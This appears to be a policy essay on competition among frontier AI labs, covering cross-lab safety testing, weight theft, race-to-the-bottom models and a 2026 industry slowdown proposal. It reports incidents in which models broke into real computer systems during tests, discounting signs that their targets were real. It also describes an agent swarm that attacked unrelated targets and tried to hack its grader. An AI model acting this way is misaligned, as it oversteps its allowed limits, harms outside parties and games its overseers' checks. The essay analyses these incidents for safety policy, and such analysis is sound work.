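Rival labs can try different ways of making models safe. If one method fails, another lab may already have a better one. This helps only if the labs do try different methods and the successful lab tells the others what worked.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which gives some idea of how far their research overlaps. OpenAI (2025) found that many of Anthropic's tests were closely aligned with its own research agenda, including tests of whether models would help people do harm. The two labs were therefore mostly looking for the same problems, though Anthropic also tested for some things that OpenAI described as less conventional, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior."

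Overlap can be useful because two teams that study deception separately can check each other's results. A problem goes unstudied only if both teams ignore it.

Researchers outside the labs might look where the labs don't, but Marciniak argues that many lack the computing power to reproduce or challenge the labs' claims about frontier models. Universities can get cloud credits from the large platform firms, but then they depend on companies they may need to criticise. Adding another frontier lab does little to solve either problem. Giving universities their own computing power might add more variety to safety research than adding a fourth lab that uses the same methods as the other three.

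### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published the results on August 27.

The models had different weaknesses. Claude was slightly better than o3 at following its operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to make models invent facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and invented more. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that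 GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

These differences suggest that a weakness in one lab's model needn't appear in another's, which would help labs back each other up. They are consistent with the finding on correlated errors, because models can make many of the same factual mistakes and still respond differently to a request for drug recipes.

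As a safety check, the exercise had several limits. The models were already on sale, so testing couldn't have stopped a dangerous release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. For one set of tests, OpenAI reused conversations that people had designed to break its own models, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

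Automatic grading may become a bigger problem as AI does more of the testing. Anthropic has released Petri, a free tool listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* that uses AI agents to build test situations for other models. Anyone can use such a tool without a formal agreement between labs. But when Kim and colleagues had one model grade others' answers, it scored weaker models too highly because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family, so a rival's model is a better judge, though still not an independent one.

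### Why the labs didn't keep testing each other

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly formalized the arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the proposed contract, each lab would have tested the other's released models through the kind of connection business customers use, and promised not to keep the other's data. The deal excluded unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report.

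The labs then dropped the deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the reasons are unknown but suggests some possible ones. A rival that tests a model learns where it fails, and could use its answers to train a cheaper copy. A rival's written warning could also cost a lab a lot of money in court if the lab released the model anyway and somebody got hurt.

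The proposed terms gave labs little reason to worry about secrets, because paying customers could already question the released models and the contract barred the labs from keeping data. The worry about lawsuits is more plausible, because a lab's lawyers might prefer not to have a list of known dangers in their files, even though the purpose of testing is to produce that list. Ehsan argues that a rule requiring every lab to take part would remove the disadvantage of going first. The rule would also make releasing a model more expensive, which large labs could afford more easily than small ones, so it might reduce the number of labs.

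Independent testers can avoid some of these conflicts. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute would keep its access to the two labs' unreleased models after a White House hold. This access gives the institute a chance to find problems before a model reaches the public, which the labs' own deal would not have given it. The hold shows that one government's decision can affect the testing of two competing labs.

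Testers also need freedom to report what they find. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards would make results easier to compare, but all three labs could miss the same danger if each tested only for what the standards covered.

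### Models from several labs break into real systems

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computers. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report similar events at the other two companies.

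Three such incidents in one year don't prove that the labs share a weakness. If each lab independently had a 90% chance of an incident that year, there would be a 73% chance that all three had one. All the large labs test whether their models can hack, and those models had become much better at it. Anthropic's disclosure may also have led other companies to search their records for similar cases.

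A shared weakness is still plausible, either in the tests or in the models. Labs may have used similar test setups and taken too little care to cut them off from the internet, which engineers could fix without changing any model. If the models share a tendency to pursue a task despite signs that the target is real, that would be harder to fix, because it could also appear outside tests.

In Anthropic's case, the setup was faulty, but Anthropic also judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The UK AI Security Institute replayed a separate incident involving Claude Mythos 5, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, so the behaviour can change.

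This evidence is about Claude, so it can't show that Gemini or Meta's model behaved as it did for the same reason. Researchers could test that by running the same scenario on every lab's models and changing one thing at a time, such as whether the model has been told that the target is real. If all the models kept attacking, switching labs would offer little protection against this failure. If only some did, their labs might be able to learn from the labs that avoided it.

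### Keeping decisive power out of one lab's hands

Finally, having several labs could limit the power of the people who control any one of them. If one lab had AI far better than anyone else's, whoever controlled it might gain an advantage in business, hacking or politics that nobody else could counter. If several labs had similar ability, the others could build defences, offer the public an alternative or expose an abuse.

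How long this protection lasts depends on whether the other labs can keep up. Suppose one lab is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. If its rivals never get the same boost, the leader does two years' worth of work in the next year while they do one, and its lead grows from three months of ordinary progress to 15. If the rivals reach the same point three months later and also double their speed, they stay three calendar months behind, which is six months of ordinary progress. The rivals are a much weaker check on the leader in the first case, even though the number of labs is the same.

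Outsiders may find it hard to tell which case applies. Public tests compare released models, but a lab may keep a stronger one to itself or share it with a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

It also matters that the labs are controlled separately. Amazon owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic but controls neither, so it can't order them to cooperate. But a supplier can have power over labs it doesn't control. Marciniak describes how a company's private decisions can work like public rules when people depend on its service, can't easily replace it, can't see how it decides and have nowhere to appeal. A cloud company that provided most of the computing for several labs could have that kind of power over all of them, though Anthropic's contracts with several suppliers make this harder.

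The law can also give one government influence over several labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so even if they could check each other's executives, they would still be subject to the same orders from Washington. Protecting against that would require strong labs in other countries, and Mistral's fundraising suggests that European labs are still far from strong enough.

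## More labs, more holders of dangerous capability, and faster racing

A second lab is a useful backup when harm requires both labs to fail, but for some harms one failure is enough. If thieves copy a powerful model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make it work), they can run it without its safeguards, however well other labs protect their own weights. A lab that recklessly releases a dangerous model can do similar damage. Each extra lab is one more place where a theft or reckless release could happen, and it may push the others to hurry.

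### When one failure is enough

Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that three labs all keep their weights safe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of at least one theft. For n labs that each fail with probability q, the formula is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each lab independently carries a 10% risk, the combined risk is 41% with five labs and 65% with ten. To keep the combined risk of three labs at 10%, each would have to cut its own risk to about 3.5%.

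The formula overstates the danger if the labs' failures have a common cause, such as a flaw in security software that they all use. That is the reverse of what common causes do to backups:

| Share of failures with a common cause | At least one of three labs fails | At least one of five labs fails | All three labs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 41% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 22% | 33% | 3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

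Assuming independence also overstates the risk if labs learn from each other's mistakes, or if the thieves have only enough skilled people to attack one lab. In the second case, they would probably choose the lab with the weakest security, so a careless newcomer could matter more than the number of labs. If thefts are independent, and two labs each have a 10% risk while a third has a 30% risk, the chance of at least one theft is 43%.

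Only labs with sufficiently dangerous models count toward the risk of theft, so a platform firm that funds a lab far behind the leaders adds little to that risk until the lab catches up.

### The most optimistic lab decides

Even careful labs can release a harmful model. Suppose several labs have similar models and each honestly tries to work out whether releasing its model would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the net benefit and others will underestimate it. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic lab determines whether such a model is released. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

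Suppose a release would do 1 unit of harm, and each lab's estimate of its effect has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single lab has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. The chance that at least one lab makes this mistake is 40% with three labs and 58% with five.

These figures also assume that the labs' errors are independent. Labs that read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the group's chance of a harmful release closer to that of a single lab. If three labs averaged their independent estimates and all followed the result, the chance of a harmful release would fall to about 4%. But that requires an agreement, and a lab that disagreed could still go ahead.

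The unilateralist's curse reduces the protection a careful lab provides by holding back a model. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, for example, protected the public only as long as no other lab released something similar.

### Trading safety for speed

The risk each lab runs may depend on how many rivals it has. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

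Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

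Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If they all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also runs a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

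s = μ / (e × n)

With μ and e both equal to 1, teams choose a safety level of 50% when two are racing and 20% when five are, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up could win only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a working AI. Letting the leader win is worth the same to it (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so it has no reason to try. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.2 to discourage the runner-up. Extra teams make such narrow leads more common. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it.

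In the third case, each team knows only its own skill. The formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by being the most skilled team instead of the least. Adding teams then raises the risk, whatever the teams know about skill levels. When μ is 5, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. Adding teams then lowers the risk if each knows only its own skill, because only unskilled teams skimp on precautions and an unskilled team is less likely to win against more competitors.

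Frontier labs probably don't fit this exception. They sell their models, so rivals can test them, although labs know less about each other's unreleased work. That puts them closer to the bottom row, where extra teams make things worse.

The model makes two strong assumptions: that even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The first may make the model overstate the danger of extra labs, while the second may make it understate that danger because it excludes disasters caused by someone who steals a losing lab's weights.

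### When second place is worth something

A lab can evidently fall behind for a few months without losing everything. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, even though several of its models disappointed users that quarter. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing to build a dangerous military technology, suggests that this matters for safety because races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins. Information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because states may compete harder if they discover they are close and less if they discover they are far apart.

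Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to AI labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a later lab can still win. Faster research also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of every lab. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the industry's total hazard by at least

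N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting. κ (kappa) measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the harm, and the second because each new rival is one more lab to take the prize from. In Gan's main example, the results are:

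| Labs | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Months to reach the final level of AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on research. Only the change in risk when labs join or leave comes from the model itself.

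Even that depends on the table's assumption that three labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than two, so the extra risk comes entirely from racing. When Gan instead gave each lab a fixed hazard of its own, the reduction needed to accept a month's delay was about 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each lab therefore races a little less hard as the number of labs rises beyond three. Total risk still rose with every lab Gan added, up to five, because more labs could go wrong.

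How much a lead helps a lab matters about as much as the number of labs. If a month's lead improved a lab's odds only half as much, the chance of catastrophe with three labs would fall from 75% to 49%, slightly below the figure for two labs. Cloud marketplaces might help, because being first is worth less if the insurer can easily move from Claude to a better model that arrives six months later. But easy switching also means that customers leave faster when a lab falls behind, which gives the lab a reason to hurry its next release. Gan's model has a single prize, so it can't show which effect is larger.

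Labs that resemble each other may also race harder. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two labs that can each release a model now or test it first. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of being unsafe, a safe model earns 1, and an unsafe one costs 1 in damages. Releasing now then loses 0.10 on average. Waiting for a perfect test would avoid that loss, but if both models are safe, a lab that released first will have 90% of the later market instead of half.

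If the two models' flaws are unrelated, both are safe about 20% of the time. The early lead is then worth 0.20 × 0.4, or 0.08, which is too little for a lab to release first alone. If the models share all their flaws, both are safe 45% of the time and the lead is worth 0.18, so both labs release without waiting. Similar models therefore make labs more likely to release without waiting, and they are also poor backups for each other.

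Choi and colleagues found that competition can also make labs too slow to release. When tests are poor and the two labs' models have much in common, each lab may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both may keep waiting even when they would earn more in total by releasing.

### Does the platforms' money close the gap?

Money from a platform firm can keep another lab in the race or give an existing lab more to spend. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that these two uses of money can have opposite effects on safety. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed amount among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm more always speeds up development, but whether it raises the risk depends on how many firms there are.

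When there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer because they can invest in safety as well as speed. But above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. In a market that crowded, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

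Amazon's $5 billion investment in Anthropic in April 2026 went to a lab that already had other investors, so it probably made an existing competitor richer instead of saving one from closure. Under the model, this may have helped safety if the frontier has only a few serious competitors, but nobody has measured the critical number for real labs. While computing hardware is scarce, more for Anthropic may also mean less for another lab.

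How much a platform firm's support narrows the gap between labs depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a lab would be 12 months behind the leader with no outside money, eight months behind with money from ordinary investors, and six months behind with money and computing power from Amazon. Amazon's support then closes only two months of the gap, because ordinary investors would have closed the other four.

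The platforms' money was probably hardest to replace in 2023, when Anthropic was small and unproven. By April 2026, other investors could probably have replaced most of what Amazon paid, but the data centres would have been harder to replace. By then, the platforms probably affected the gap mainly by getting machines to a lab sooner.

The known conditions on Amazon's and Google's funding reward growth. Amazon owns shares in both labs, so it has little reason to care which one wins. It also sells both of them computing for research, so it earns money while they race.

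How dangerous a narrower gap is depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's skill, halving the lead halves the leader's safety unless the lead was already large enough for full precautions. Gan's formula implies a much smaller effect. When three labs are level, getting a month ahead raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5% by improving its odds of winning the prize. For a lab already a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other, another month adds about 2.1%, though Gan's own results are for equal labs. If the prize can go to a latecomer, narrowing the gap should do less to make the leader hurry.

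*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, finds that when hostility is moderate, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Helping it catch up could therefore add a second source of danger. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that leaving a competitor behind is also risky. In the experiment, people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and falling behind was linked to riskier choices. This is only weak evidence about labs, because the main findings came from exploratory analysis and players in a game have less to lose than a company does.

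### Cheaper models and models anyone can download

Competition among labs can also increase misuse by lowering the price of AI, which helps criminals as well as Amazon and its customers. In the earlier example of complements, customers bought 33.3 units of AI work when there was one lab and 50 when several labs competed, an increase of 50%. If one use in 10,000 is an attempt at fraud or hacking in both cases, the number of attempts also rises by 50%.

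The real increase could be smaller, because a slightly higher price won't deter a criminal who expects to steal a million dollars. It could also be larger if competition leaves labs with less money to watch for misuse. Customers can also try another lab after one bans them. If each of three labs independently catches 80% of the criminals who sign up, a criminal who tries all three has a 49% chance of getting past at least one.

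A lab loses even this control when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone with suitable machines can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the lab can't take it back. One lab that publishes its weights can create more holders of a dangerous capability than a large number of labs that keep theirs private. Platform firms can influence this by choosing which labs to fund, but if Amazon stopped selling an open model on Bedrock, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

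How far open models trail the leaders therefore matters. If the gap is six months, a lab that discovers its new model is good at hacking has about six months to help others repair their software before anyone can download something similar. More labs near the frontier would shorten that time. Suppose each rival is equally likely to match the model on any date in the next year, and will then release its version to everyone. The average wait before the first release is six months with one rival, three months with three, and two months with five.

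By contrast, openness reduces racing in Gan's model. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. Gan calls this an ideal case, because real labs publish late and keep some findings private. The model also considers only a catastrophe in which AI escapes its developers' control, and leaves out criminals who use the published findings, so the result doesn't support publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

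### Do customers and courts reward safer labs?

All these race models treat safety mainly as a cost, but customers may pay for it. Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a lab shows that a safe model can also be a leading one and so pushes competitors to improve. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that this sometimes works. Customers complain about unreliable models, and once one lab fixes the problem, the others have to follow.

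In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out when such pressure is strong enough. In Tsoy's setup, one AI provider sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and then compete for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency's reputation suffers. The provider still has a reason to prevent this, because a safer model is worth more to the agency and the provider can therefore negotiate a higher fee.

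Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a more reliable product takes customers from rivals. The model's provider may invest too little, because its safety work helps every firm that uses the model but it collects only part of that benefit in fees.

Tsoy adds that these results "should not qualitatively depend on the number of upstream model providers." If the travel agency can turn to a second provider, it can bargain for a lower fee. But each provider still earns the same extra amount from making its model a little safer, so each invests as much in safety as before. If that held for frontier labs, the fear that competition reduces investment in safety would be largely mistaken.

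The argument depends on customers finding it costly to switch providers. If switching were free, providers would cut their fees until they earned nothing, and all but one would leave. The insurer faces these costs, but a platform firm that makes models interchangeable is trying to reduce them.

In Tsoy's model, the provider's return on safety work grows with the number of firms it serves. If three providers split the firms equally, each spreads the cost over a third as many. When half the benefit of scale carries over to the firms' own tasks (a transfer exponent of 0.5) and the firms also do safety training, each provider would collect only a ninth as much safety data. The firms would make up the difference at their own expense, so their products would be as safe as before. But if the firms had been relying entirely on the provider, total safety could fall.

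Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and here the comparison with frontier labs is weakest. The insurer cares whether Claude writes accurate letters, and it can test for that. If thieves stole Claude's weights and used them to attack a hospital, the insurer's letters would be just as accurate. The insurer therefore has little reason to pay Anthropic more to prevent the theft, and no safety training it did itself could make up for Anthropic's poor security.

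The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. A lab that delays a release for more tests may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

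Courts could discourage some early releases by making labs pay for the harm they cause. In Choi and colleagues' example of two labs whose models share all their flaws, raising damages from 1 to 1.5 would make both labs wait for the test. But making a lab pay for all the harm could make it too cautious. If customers gain $2 for each $1 of a lab's profit, a lab without competitors releases at the right time when it pays for a third of the harm. Competing labs may still release too early under that rule, because each wants the first-mover's share of the market.

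The effect on safety also depends on whether new liability is added or existing liability is moved from one company to another. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the travel agency's liability to the provider leaves safety unchanged because the provider raises its fee. Adding new liability increases safety work if that work can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost may leave both companies with less to spend on safety.

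Liability is least effective for the largest disasters, because a lab can't lose more than it is worth. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion, but a lab worth $1.5 trillion would expect to lose only $15 billion. Amazon, with 14.6% of the lab's shares, would expect to lose about $2.2 billion of that. Both would treat the release as far less dangerous than it is.

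Many legal scholars doubt ordinary liability law works well for such extraordinary risks, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). One proposal is to award larger punitive damages after a near miss, so that a lab pays for the risk it took before an actual disaster leaves it unable to pay. Another is for frontier labs to jointly own an insurer, in effect covering each other's catastrophic losses. Each lab would then have a financial reason to check its rivals' precautions, and a careless newcomer would raise every lab's insurance costs.

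## Can several labs slow down together?

Labs that race because their rivals do might all prefer to slow down. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier labs publicly backed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development or release of more capable models. To pace together, the labs would need an agreement that each has a reason to keep and that American courts would allow. Such an agreement is harder to keep with more labs, and the measures that would help labs keep it also make it easier to challenge in court.

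### The arithmetic of keeping an agreement

Economists study such agreements with repeated games, in which the same firms compete over many periods and can punish each other for cheating. The standard example is price fixing. Suppose n equal firms agree on a high price and together make a profit of 100 each period, so each makes 100/n. A firm that secretly undercuts the rest takes the whole 100 for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit from then on.

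Let δ (delta) be the value a firm puts on a dollar next period, as a fraction of a dollar now. Keeping the agreement is worth

(100/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (100/n) / (1 − δ)

Cheating is worth 100. The firm therefore keeps the agreement only if (100/n) / (1 − δ) is at least 100, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms can keep an agreement if each values next period's profit at 50% or more of this period's, but with five firms the threshold is 80%. Each of the five earns only 20 by keeping the agreement and could earn 100 by breaking it, so it gives up 80 today in return for its share of later profits.

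An agreement to slow down is harder to sustain when the labs are unequal. A lab that gets a share s of the profit keeps the agreement only if δ, the value it places on next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − s. If two labs each earn 45% of the profit and a third earns 10%, the third must value the next period at 90% of this one, as if it were one of ten equal labs. A platform firm that keeps a struggling lab at the frontier may therefore be adding the member with the most to gain from cheating. The formula overstates that gain if the small lab has too few machines to serve the whole market. The larger labs could also reduce the problem by letting it catch up before everyone slows down.

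### Why research is harder to police than prices

A firm can't win customers with a low price without telling them about it, so price fixers often catch cheats quickly. A lab can train a better model in private, and its rivals may learn of it only when it goes on sale. If the cheating stays secret for k months, the cheat collects 100 in each of them. The agreement then holds only if

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

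where δ is now the value of next month compared with this one. If each lab puts that value at 95%, the limits are:

| Number of equal labs | Lowest δᵏ that keeps the agreement | Longest the cheating can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 13 months |
| Three | 67% | 7 months |
| Five | 80% | 4 months |
| Ten | 90% | 2 months |

Suppose each lab values a payoff a month away at 95% of the same payoff today. If rivals need six months to notice a secret training run, three labs can keep an agreement to slow down, but five can't. If inspectors could find the run within three months, five labs could keep one too. At this rate, a lab values a payoff a year away at only 54% of the same payoff today. That is very impatient for an ordinary company, but a lab may fear that a rival's breakthrough will end the contest before the payoff arrives.

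Retaliation also works less well against a lab that cheats on a slowdown than against a firm that cheats on a price-fixing agreement. Price fixers can wipe out a cheat's advantage by cutting their own prices, but a lab that has secretly gained six months of progress keeps that lead after the others start racing again. If the lead is enough to win outright, the others can't retaliate.

A joint slowdown is easier to sustain than price fixing in one respect. It may reduce the risk of a disaster that would hurt all the labs, so a lab that takes the risk seriously has less to gain from cheating. But a slowdown could also let labs spend less on research without losing customers, and outsiders can't easily tell which benefit attracted them.

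### Amodei's proposal and the first replies

By June 2026, Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, without halting training.

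Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded its work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

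Under the plan, each lab would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its training process as well as its finished products. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In the repeated game, evaluators are valuable because they shorten the time a lab can cheat unnoticed.

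*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

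Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei had written that labs could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Those terms suit the leader better than a lab in fourth place, which would be agreeing to stay fourth.

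On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he didn't name Anthropic and was giving a personal opinion. Ferguson was concerned about the combination of the two requests. Regulations can make it expensive for newcomers to enter the market, and an exemption would let the existing labs limit competition among themselves.

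Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The provision seems to have been dropped during later negotiations.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want the court to stop the agreement and award them three times their damages. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

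The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own words, and have no leaked emails or minutes of secret meetings. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They say Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating. They treat Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent, though they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

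Executives can agree that a slowdown would be wise without promising each other anything, so the public praise for Amodei's essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. Lehane's statement may help the plaintiffs more, because it shows that three of the companies were already working together. Much depends on what they discussed, since discussing security would be much easier to defend than setting a common limit on training. The plaintiffs would also have to show that slower progress harmed them, which means estimating how good the models would otherwise have been. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

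### The White House chooses audits over pacing

On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia were at the meeting and that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

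Audits can help verify an agreement on pace, but the accord was not an agreement on pace. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A few days later, Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, dismissed the accord and called on Congress to help regulate AI, describing the technology industry's attempts at self-regulation as "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

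Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration has also accused the labs of "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors. It describes a request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, while Amodei's essay had mentioned only a narrow waiver. A waiver that let labs exchange test results would not necessarily let them agree to delay a model, so the administration may have been rejecting more than Amodei had publicly asked for.

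### An exemption, guidance or the law as it stands

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court might put a coordinated pause in this group, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

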